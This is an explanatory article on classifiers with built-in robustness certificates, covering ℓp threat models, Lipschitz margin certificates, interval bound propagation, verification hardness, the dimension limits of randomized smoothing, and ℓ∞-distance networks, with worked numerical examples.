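# Classifiers with built-in robustness certificates for particular norms

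## Robustness certificates, norms and threat models

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a computer file, to one of a fixed set of classes. A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the assigned class. For an ordinary neural network, finding this proof usually requires a separate verification program. Some classifiers are built so that the proof follows directly from their structure, often with a single run of the model. These include networks whose neurons measure distances, classifiers that compare an input with stored examples, ensembles of small decision trees, and models whose output is monotone or convex in the input.

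Interest in robustness certificates grew out of the discovery of adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent groups. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem to find the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers that year and coined the term "adversarial example". Random noise of the same size rarely causes such errors, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the weakness.

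Many defences come with no proof of robustness. The best known is adversarial training, which searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and then trains on the result, but this search can miss harmful perturbations. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a network still classified correctly under a standard gradient-based attack of 200 steps with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search over changes of the same size found an image that the network classified as a "two".

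### Measuring a change

A robustness proof needs a precise threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Most work allows every change δ of size at most ε, measured in an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any entry, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ0 count, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of changed entries. The change (3, −4) therefore has size 4 in ℓ∞, 5 in ℓ2, 7 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ0. For images, an ℓ∞ threat model lets the attacker shift every pixel slightly, while an ℓ0 threat model allows drastic edits to a few pixels.

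The exact robustness of a prediction, correct or not, is the size of the minimal perturbation, meaning the distance from the input to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance because it finds one such input. A certificate gives a lower bound, called the certified radius, by proving that no such input lies within that distance. The two bounds can be far apart, and a small certified radius may reflect either a fragile prediction or a weak proof.

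Researchers rate a whole model by its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate that reaches ε. If a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and the certificate reaches ε on 6,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy is 60%. Its true robust accuracy at ε is therefore at least 60%. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and a confidently wrong prediction can be stable too.

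### The linear classifier

A linear classifier is the one familiar model whose exact robustness fits in a single formula. Suppose it computes the score s(x) = w·x + b and predicts the first class when the score is positive. A change δ moves the score by w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits the movement:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖q is the dual of ‖·‖p, and it bounds how much a linear function can change under a perturbation of size one. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The attacker needs a perturbation of size at least s/‖w‖q to bring a score s down to zero. Some perturbation always attains equality in Hölder's inequality, so s/‖w‖q is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

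Take weights (3, −4) and a score of 2.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Radius | A smallest change that brings the score to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−2/7, 2/7) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: max(3, 4) = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

Under ℓ∞, the attacker changes both features by the maximum amount, each in its harmful direction. Under ℓ1, the attacker puts the whole budget into the feature with the larger weight. The radius differs across the three rows even though the model and input are the same, so a radius can't be interpreted without its norm. A radius can be converted from one norm to another, but the resulting guarantee can be much weaker when the input has many entries.

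### The margin certificate

Deep networks have no such closed formula, but a weaker property goes a long way. A function f is L-Lipschitz in a norm if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. The smallest such L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. Let f produce one score per class, and let the margin be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that the prediction cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

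radius = c × margin / L, with c = 2^(1/p)/2.

The proof bounds how far the scores must move before another class ties with the winner. Let m be the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's. In any ℓp norm, the smallest change that closes this gap lowers the winner's score by m/2 and raises the rival's by m/2. (In ℓ1, other splits are equally small.) This change has ℓp length 2^(1/p) × m/2, so the vector of scores must move at least that far. A perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖p, so ‖δ‖p must be at least 2^(1/p) × m/(2L). Since m is never smaller than the margin, the bound also holds with the margin in place of m. The constant c is therefore 1/2 for ℓ∞, 1/√2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1.

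In the linear example, suppose the two classes have scores s/2 and −s/2, so that the margin is s = 2. This pair of scores has Lipschitz constant 7/2 in ℓ∞, half the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so the formula gives a radius of (1/2) × 2/(7/2) = 2/7, as before. For a curved function, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance to the boundary, because the function rarely stretches distances by the full factor L all the way there. If only L and the margin are known, however, no larger radius can be certified, because some function with those values changes its prediction exactly at the certified radius.

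The remaining task is to know L. Networks are compositions of layers, and Lipschitz constants multiply under composition. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − x′‖.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU therefore never increases the distance between two inputs, but the weighted sums between ReLUs can. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, and dividing a certificate by 1,024 makes it too small to be useful.

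That product can also be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁, x₂/2) and the next maps (y₁, y₂) to (y₁/2, 2y₂). Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that for three-layer ReLU networks, even approximating the true constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard, which means no algorithm is known or expected to do it efficiently in every case. Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid the problem by using only layers with constant 1. The product is then 1 at any depth, and training has to produce large margins under that constraint.

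### Propagating bounds

The main alternative, bound propagation, keeps an ordinary network and computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value its neurons can take under the allowed changes. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns these into a centre Wμ + b and a half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies an increasing activation function, such as ReLU, to both ends of the interval. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

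A small example shows the method and its weakness. The input is (0.6, 0.4), and each entry may move by 0.1. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 and the other computes 2x₁ + x₂, so their intervals are centred at 0.1 and 1.6. The half-widths are (1 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.2 and (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the intervals [−0.1, 0.3] and [1.3, 1.9]. The ReLU changes the first to [0, 0.3] and leaves the second unchanged. The network's final score is the second neuron minus the first minus 1.1, and a positive score means the first class. The score is 0.4 at the unperturbed input, but IBP's lower bound is 1.3 − 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, IBP gives no certificate.

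The prediction is robust, since the true minimum is 0.1. The IBP bound combines the lowest value of the second neuron, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest value of the first, which requires x₁ = 0.7. Intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x₁, and the resulting looseness accumulates in deep networks.

Training can produce weights for which the crude interval bounds are reasonably tight. Gowal and colleagues form a vector of worst-case scores for each training image, using the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Their loss combines the usual classification error with the error on this vector. They start with the ordinary loss and ε = 0, then gradually raise ε and the weight of the worst-case term. In their experiments, that weight ends at one half.

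The resulting network is still an ordinary one, and its guarantee depends on the weights that training produced. Different weights in the same architecture could make the intervals useless. In a model with a built-in guarantee, the proof holds for every setting of the weights, including the random values before training starts. An untrained network of 1-Lipschitz layers already satisfies the margin certificate, although its predictions are poor and its margins small. Training changes the accuracy and the size of the certified radius.

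### Why exact verification is hard

One could also compute the exact minimum score for an ordinary network. In the example above, the second neuron is positive throughout the allowed range, so its ReLU has no effect. The first can be active (positive) or inactive (zero), which gives two cases. If it is active, the score is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, with minimum 0.1. If it is inactive, the score is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.1, with minimum 0.3. Each case is a linear problem, which computers solve quickly, and the exact answer is the smaller minimum, 0.1.

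Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that verifying a network with n ReLUs can force a solver to work through 2^n linear sub-problems. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, so the worst case is about 10^90 sub-problems. Their solver succeeded on several properties because it could ignore many ReLUs during the search. They also claimed that the verification problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the 2017 proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output.

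These are worst-case results, but the hard cases need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network, even after small random noise has been added to every weight. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify. In practice, verification tools keep improving. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines a tighter form of bound propagation with systematic case splitting. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

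### How far apart the classes lie

No classifier can be robust if differently labelled inputs lie too close together. A dataset is r-separated if any two points with different labels are more than 2r apart. The factor is 2 because if two such points were closer than 2r, their midpoint would lie within r of both, and a classifier could not give it both labels.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation of standard image datasets in ℓ∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, which gives r ≈ 0.369. In CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the distance is 0.212 and r = 0.106. The radii usually tested are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 ≈ 0.031 for CIFAR-10, so r is more than three times the tested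 radius for CIFAR-10 but only about 23% larger for MNIST. A single mislabelled duplicate can reduce the minimum separation to zero. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, before its minimum separation became meaningful.

Separation is also sufficient, at least on the training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, score each class by minus the distance to its nearest training example. At a training point, the true class scores 0 and, by separation, every other class scores below −2r, so the margin exceeds 2r. Because the score function is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, half the margin is a certified radius, which gives a certificate of radius r at every training point.

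This classifier has memorised its data, so its success on that data is no evidence of how it will perform on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that even when a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, there may be too little data to learn one that is both. The measured separations show that overlap between the classes is not what limits robust accuracy on these benchmarks, but they do not show that any training method can learn an accurate and robust classifier.

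### Where a built-in certificate comes from

The margin certificate requires a limit on how much the network can increase the distance between two inputs. If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the gap between the top two scores converts directly into a radius within which the prediction cannot change. Distance networks and related models use this certificate.

Distances to stored points give a certificate because, by the triangle inequality, moving an input by ε changes its distance to any stored point by at most ε. If the nearest stored point of the predicted class is 0.3 away and the nearest of any other class is 0.9 away, the attacker must move the input by at least (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3 to make the two distances equal.

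A third source of certificates is a constraint on the shape of the classifier's function. A decision tree's output is piecewise constant, so a change to the input has no effect until some feature crosses a split threshold. A monotone score never falls when chosen features increase, so an attacker who can only increase those features cannot push it below the decision threshold, however large the change. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. If a convex score is positive at an input, the tangent plane there is a linear classifier whose score never exceeds the original. The formula for linear classifiers, with the gradient in place of the weights, then gives a certified radius, but only for the class with positive scores.

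## How a certificate weakens when the norm changes

The structure that gives a model its certificate also determines the certificate's norm. A network whose layers preserve Euclidean length certifies an ℓ2 ball around the input, and one whose neurons compute ℓ∞ distances certifies an ℓ∞ ball. Either certificate also covers some attacks measured in another norm, because every ball contains a smaller ball of each other norm, but for images that smaller ball can be too small to matter.

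### Inequalities between the norms

For any change δ with d entries,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1.

The first inequality holds because the square of the largest absolute value is one term in the sum of squares. The second holds because squaring the sum of absolute values gives the sum of squares plus nonnegative cross terms. The three norms are equal when δ changes a single entry.

In the other direction,

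‖δ‖2 ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞, ‖δ‖1 ≤ √d ‖δ‖2, ‖δ‖1 ≤ d ‖δ‖∞.

The first and third hold because no entry exceeds the largest one. The second is Hölder's inequality applied to the absolute values of δ's entries and a vector of d ones, whose Euclidean length is √d. All three become equalities when δ changes every entry by the same amount.

Suppose a model has an ℓ2 certificate of radius r. If the input has d dimensions, an ℓ∞ change of size t can have ℓ2 length up to t√d, so the certificate covers the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius t only if t√d ≤ r. Conversions between other norms follow in the same way.

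| Certificate of radius r in | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| ℓ2 | r | r | r/√d |
| ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4. Researchers often test ℓ2 certificates on this dataset at a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest edit is 1/255. If the attacker has to submit such a file, the converted guarantee covers no altered image.

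To cover the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74, more than twelve times 36/255. This is the distance from the center of the ℓ∞ ball to its corners, where every entry changes by the maximum, but typical changes are also long. If each entry changes by a random amount drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, the Euclidean length is close to (8/255) × √(d/3), or about 1.0.

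An ℓ∞ certificate keeps its radius in every column of the table, but that radius can also be smaller than the radii researchers test in other norms. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees 8/255 in ℓ2, less than a quarter of the 36/255 that researchers test. Guaranteeing 36/255 in ℓ2 by conversion would take an ℓ∞ radius of 36/255. No classifier can have that radius at every correctly labelled training image, because some images from different classes are within 0.212 of each other in ℓ∞, which is less than twice the radius.

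### What current ℓ2 certificates are worth in ℓ∞

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled a network with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1 to up to two billion parameters. Its main layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length. Earlier designs computed such matrices from unconstrained parameters, which took considerable computation. LipNeXt updates each matrix during training by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal matrix, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch.

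The network also needs to combine information from neighbouring pixels, which image classifiers usually do with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all ℓ2 distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions.

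On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% clean accuracy after training with extra images from a generative model. The last column below shows each ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | ℓ∞ radius that it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 | 68.6% | 1.30/255 |
| 108/255 | 55.8% | 1.95/255 |

Even the largest of these radii, once converted to the other norm, is less than a quarter of 8/255. Without the extra images, a version with 256 million parameters has 85.0% clean accuracy and certifies 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at the three radii. An older network, AOL, certifies more at 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

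Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 512-million-parameter version has 63.6% clean accuracy and certifies 55.2% at 36/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter model for each of two radii. The model for radius 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy and certifies 41.2%, and the model for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and certifies 22.4%. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255.

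By the margin certificate, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.20 to certify an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but a margin of 2.46 to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 by conversion from ℓ2.

### Why the factor is a worst case

The factors √d and d depend on the shapes of the norm balls, not on the model. They limit what a certificate in the first norm alone can guarantee in the second, but the model's true robustness in the second norm may be much greater.

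For a linear classifier, the difference can be calculated exactly. Its ℓ∞ radius is s/‖w‖1 and its ℓ2 radius is s/‖w‖2, so the ratio of the first to the second is ‖w‖2/‖w‖1. This ratio equals 1/√d only if all the weights have the same magnitude. If the classifier uses a single feature, the two radii are equal. If it gives equal weight to 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and ignores the rest, its ℓ∞ radius is one tenth of its ℓ2 radius. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d would instead give 1/55.4 of it, which underestimates the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of about 5.5.

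A similar calculation is possible in principle for a deep network. Luo and colleagues define a Lipschitz constant with one norm for the input and another for the output. If a network has constant 1 in ℓ2, its constant from ℓ∞ inputs to ℓ2 outputs is at most √d, and a direct analysis may give a smaller value. Working layer by layer in ℓ∞ is usually worse, because an n × n orthogonal matrix can stretch ℓ∞ distances by a factor of up to √n, and multiplying such factors over ten layers gives a far looser bound than applying the factor √d once at the input.

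Networks need layers designed for ℓ∞ to get good ℓ∞ certificates from their structure alone. Networks that only bound their weights can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d) on some simple functions. For a Euclidean nearest-prototype classifier, however, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can be calculated directly.

### The dimension barrier for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier most often assigns to randomly noisy copies of the input. Its certificates come from sampling, so they hold with high probability instead of certainty. The designer can choose the noise, which raises the question of whether noise designed for ℓ∞ can avoid the loss of a factor of √d.

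With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each entry, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the certified ℓp radius for p ≥ 2 as

σ / (2 d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 2 the dimension disappears. For ℓ∞, where 1/p is zero, the formula is simply the ℓ2 radius divided by √d.

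Other noise gives little escape. Kumar and colleagues consider independent, identically distributed noise in each entry, symmetric about zero, with standard deviation σ and continuous support. Let the base classifier depend only on the sum of the entries. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who adds t to every entry moves the sum by td, with no cancellation, so t need only be of order σ/√d to compete with the noise. For p₁ ≥ 1/2, this argument gives the upper limit

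σ / (2√2 d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ∞ radius of about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, and the limit for any such noise is about 16/255. For ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, the same settings give 0.76/255 and 2.3/255. A better noise distribution might therefore increase the radius by a factor of about three in these examples, but it cannot remove the dependence on d. Uniform noise in a cube gives a smaller ℓ∞ radius, of order 1/d.

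Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. For a certificate to hold for every base classifier, shifting the noise by any allowed change must leave its distribution almost the same. They prove that for p > 2 and a fixed radius, this requires the variance of at least 99% of the noise entries to grow at least as fast as d^(1−2/p). For ℓ∞, the variance must grow at least in proportion to d while pixel values stay in a fixed range, so the noise eventually overwhelms the image. They conclude that certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

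The most general of the three results even lets the noise distribution vary from one input to another. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, require two properties of a smoothing scheme:

- If some base classifier gives a class probability of at least 1/2 + s at an input, that probability stays at least 1/2 at every input less than ε away.
- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier gives a class probabilities that differ by at least a.

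The second condition is weak, since it lets the base classifier be chosen separately for each pair of inputs. It only rules out noise so wide that distant inputs become indistinguishable. The theorem states that if s/a is below a universal constant, then ε is at most of order

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

The limit on the certified radius scales with the input dimension d as 1/√d in ℓ∞ and as d^(−1/4) in ℓ4. For p between 1 and 2, the limit does not depend on d. Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of the limit for every p ≥ 1.

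The theorem covers certificates that use only the probability of the predicted class. Yang, Duan and colleagues point out that more information about the base classifier could yield larger radii, and mention one such method that is about 100 times slower. Their proof treats two classes, so it might not cover methods that use several classes jointly, but current methods compare classes two at a time, so the theorem applies to them. The theorem does not limit the true robustness of a particular smoothed classifier, and it does not apply to deterministic networks built for ℓ∞.

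Some later methods apply the noise in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out statistically insignificant features of the data, to enlarge the certified region. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives an ℓ2 certificate for the full input from smoothing in lower dimensions. Converting that certificate to ℓ∞ still divides the radius by √d, where d is the dimension of the full input.

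### Combining certificates in two norms

An attacker may also be able to choose the norm. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) study what an ℓ1 certificate of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε∞ together guarantee in the norms between them. They take ε₁ between ε∞ and dε∞, so that neither ball contains the other.

If nothing more is known about the classifier, the answer is the largest ball that fits inside the union of the two. Its ℓ2 radius is

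√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

In high dimensions, using both certificates this way is barely better than using one alone, because the shortest change that reaches the edge of both balls puts ε∞ into one entry and spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the others.

A linear classifier gives much more. Its decision boundary is flat, so if it misses both balls it also misses their convex hull, which consists of the two balls and every line segment between them. The dual norms show how much this adds in ℓ2. The ℓ1 certificate means that ε₁‖w‖∞ ≤ s, and the ℓ∞ certificate means that ε∞‖w‖1 ≤ s. Since ‖w‖2² ≤ ‖w‖∞‖w‖1, the ℓ2 radius satisfies

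s/‖w‖2 ≥ √(ε₁ε∞),

which doesn't depend on d. Croce and Hein derive the exact radius of the largest ball inside the hull for every p. When p = 2 and ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, it equals √(ε₁ε∞).

On CIFAR-10, with ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, the ℓ1 certificate alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.036. The union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls guarantees 0.037, and their convex hull guarantees 0.125.

A certificate for the union of the two balls may not extend to their convex hull if the decision boundary is curved, because the boundary can enter the hull without touching either ball. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, so Croce and Hein apply the hull result only within the region containing the input. Their training penalty pushes the region's edges and the decision boundaries away from each training image in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance.

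They used separate verification programs to measure certified accuracy against the union of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls on the first 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, their network has 35.4% certified accuracy and 53.0% clean accuracy. None of the networks they trained by other methods exceeds 2% certified accuracy. On MNIST, with radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, their network has 79.2% certified accuracy and the others have at most 0.1%. Training for one norm left these other networks with almost no guarantee against the union.

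Models with known Lipschitz constants can combine certificates without the restriction to a linear region. Suppose the gap between two class scores has Lipschitz constant L₁ in ℓ1 and L∞ in ℓ∞. Wherever the gap's gradient exists, it has ℓ∞ norm at most L₁ and ℓ1 norm at most L∞, so its ℓ2 norm is at most √(L₁L∞). This bound is an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant for the gap, so the gap's ℓ2 radius is at least the geometric mean of its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii. This improves on the ℓ2 radius that the ℓ∞ certificate already gives only if the ℓ1 radius is larger than the ℓ∞ radius, which is not the case when the ℓ1 certificate is just the ℓ∞ certificate carried over.

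### A different radius for each coordinate

A single radius treats all features alike, which makes little sense when one is an age in years and another an income in dollars. A threat model can instead allow each entry its own limit, |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ. A linear classifier with positive score s is robust to every change in this box if

|w₁|ε₁ + … + |w_d|ε_d < s.

Here ε₁ is the limit for the first entry, not an ℓ1 radius. Interval bound propagation handles such a box with no extra work because it already allows a different half-width for each entry.

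A model with an ordinary ℓ∞ certificate can also certify a box in which each feature i can change by up to its own limit εᵢ. Dividing each feature by its εᵢ before it enters the model turns this box into an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. A certificate of radius R in the rescaled features covers changes of up to Rεᵢ in the original ones. An ℓ2 ball certified in the rescaled features is an ellipsoid in the original ones.

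Routine preprocessing also changes the norm, so two radii are comparable only if they use the same units. If a pipeline divides age by 15 years and income by 30,000 dollars, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 covers simultaneous changes of up to 1.5 years and 3,000 dollars. If it divides every pixel value by 0.25, it multiplies all distances by four, so a radius of 0.1 after preprocessing is only 0.025 on the original scale.

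Setting unequal limits on how far each feature can move can certify a much larger region than setting equal ones. For a linear classifier with weights (0.1, −4) and a score of 2, equal limits allow each feature to move by just under 2/4.1 ≈ 0.49. Unequal limits can allow the first to move by almost 10 and the second by almost 0.25, which makes the area of the box about ten times larger. However, the guarantee for the second feature is weaker, so the larger box does not protect against an attacker who can change both features by 0.4.

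Randomized smoothing has similar extensions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an asymmetric version that certifies regions wider in some directions than in others. According to *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, current asymmetric versions also perform worse as the dimension grows. If a method chooses the region's shape separately for each input, each certificate is still valid, but certified accuracy against a stated threat model counts only the inputs whose certified region contains every change the threat model allows.

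## ℓ∞-distance networks

An ordinary neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so small changes to many inputs can accumulate into a large change in its output. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the sum with a distance. Their neuron has a learned vector w and a learned bias b, and it computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

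The output depends only on the entry where x and w differ most. This makes the neuron nonlinear, so the network needs no activation function such as ReLU. Each layer applies these neurons to the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer has one neuron per class. A small distance means a close match, so the class scores are the negatives of the last layer's outputs.

### How the certificate follows

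By the triangle inequality, the distance to w changes by no more than the input moves, and the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞.

When the input changes from x to x′, the output of each neuron in a layer changes by at most ‖x − x′‖∞. The ℓ∞ norm of the change in the layer's output is the largest change in any one neuron, so it has the same bound, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. Lipschitz constants multiply under composition, so a stack of these layers is also 1-Lipschitz, whatever its width, depth or weights. The margin certificate then gives a radius of half the margin, which takes one forward pass to compute.

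For example, a single layer with two classes and no biases might have the vectors (0.2, 0.4) for class A and (0.9, 0.5) for class B. The input (0.3, 0.5) differs from A's vector by 0.1 in both coordinates, so its distance from A's vector is 0.1. Its distance from B's vector is 0.6. The scores are −0.1 and −0.6, so the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.25. Raising the first coordinate by 0.25 gives (0.55, 0.5), which is 0.35 from both vectors. The two classes tie at that point, so no larger radius would be valid.

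For other inputs, the certificate can be smaller than the true distance. The input (0.1, 0.4) is 0.1 from A's vector and 0.8 from B's, which gives a radius of 0.35, but the nearest tie is 0.4 away, at (0.5, 0.8). Raising the input's first coordinate moves it towards B but also, at first, towards A, so the difference between the two distances shrinks more slowly than in the worst case on which the certificate is based.

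The same reasoning applies to deep networks. If one entry of x − w is larger in absolute value than all the others, the neuron's output follows that entry alone, with slope 1 or −1. In a stack of such neurons, each class score therefore follows a single entry of the input, also with slope 1 or −1. If the top two scores follow different entries, an attacker can lower one and raise the other, each by the size of the perturbation, so the margin shrinks as fast as the certificate assumes. The certificate is pessimistic when both scores follow the same entry in the same direction, or when a score switches to a different entry as the perturbation grows.

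### Why the distance has to be ℓ∞

The triangle inequality also holds for ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances, so a single ℓ2-distance neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but a layer of many such neurons may not be. If n neurons each change by t, the layer's output changes by t√n in ℓ2 and nt in ℓ1. Identical neurons all change together, so a layer can reach these factors of √n and n. With 5,120 neurons, the factor is about 72 in ℓ2 and 5,120 in ℓ1. Five such layers give an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound of nearly 1.9 billion. In ℓ∞ the factor stays at 1, because the largest change across the neurons is no larger than the limit on each.

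Zhang and colleagues contrast their design with AdderNet, which uses ℓ1 distances to reduce computation by avoiding multiplications. AdderNet looks similar but has no built-in robustness guarantee, even against ℓ1 attacks. A classifier with only one layer of ℓ1 or ℓ2 distances does have a certificate in the corresponding norm, because no later layer receives the combined changes in its outputs.

### What these networks can represent

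Every ℓ∞-distance network is 1-Lipschitz, but this doesn't guarantee that such networks can represent useful functions. Zhang and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, to any accuracy, on a bounded set of inputs. If the input has d entries, d + 2 neurons per layer are enough.

The standard proof for ReLU networks adds up many small pieces, but a sum of 1-Lipschitz functions is generally not 1-Lipschitz. The new proof takes a maximum instead, which preserves the property. Let f be the target function and let z be a point on a fine grid. The function

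f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞

has the shape of a pyramid with its peak at z, where it equals f. Since f falls no faster than the pyramid does, the pyramid never rises above f. If the grid is fine enough that every input lies within ε/2 of some grid point, the pyramid at that point is at most ε below f. The maximum of all the pyramids is therefore within ε of f everywhere.

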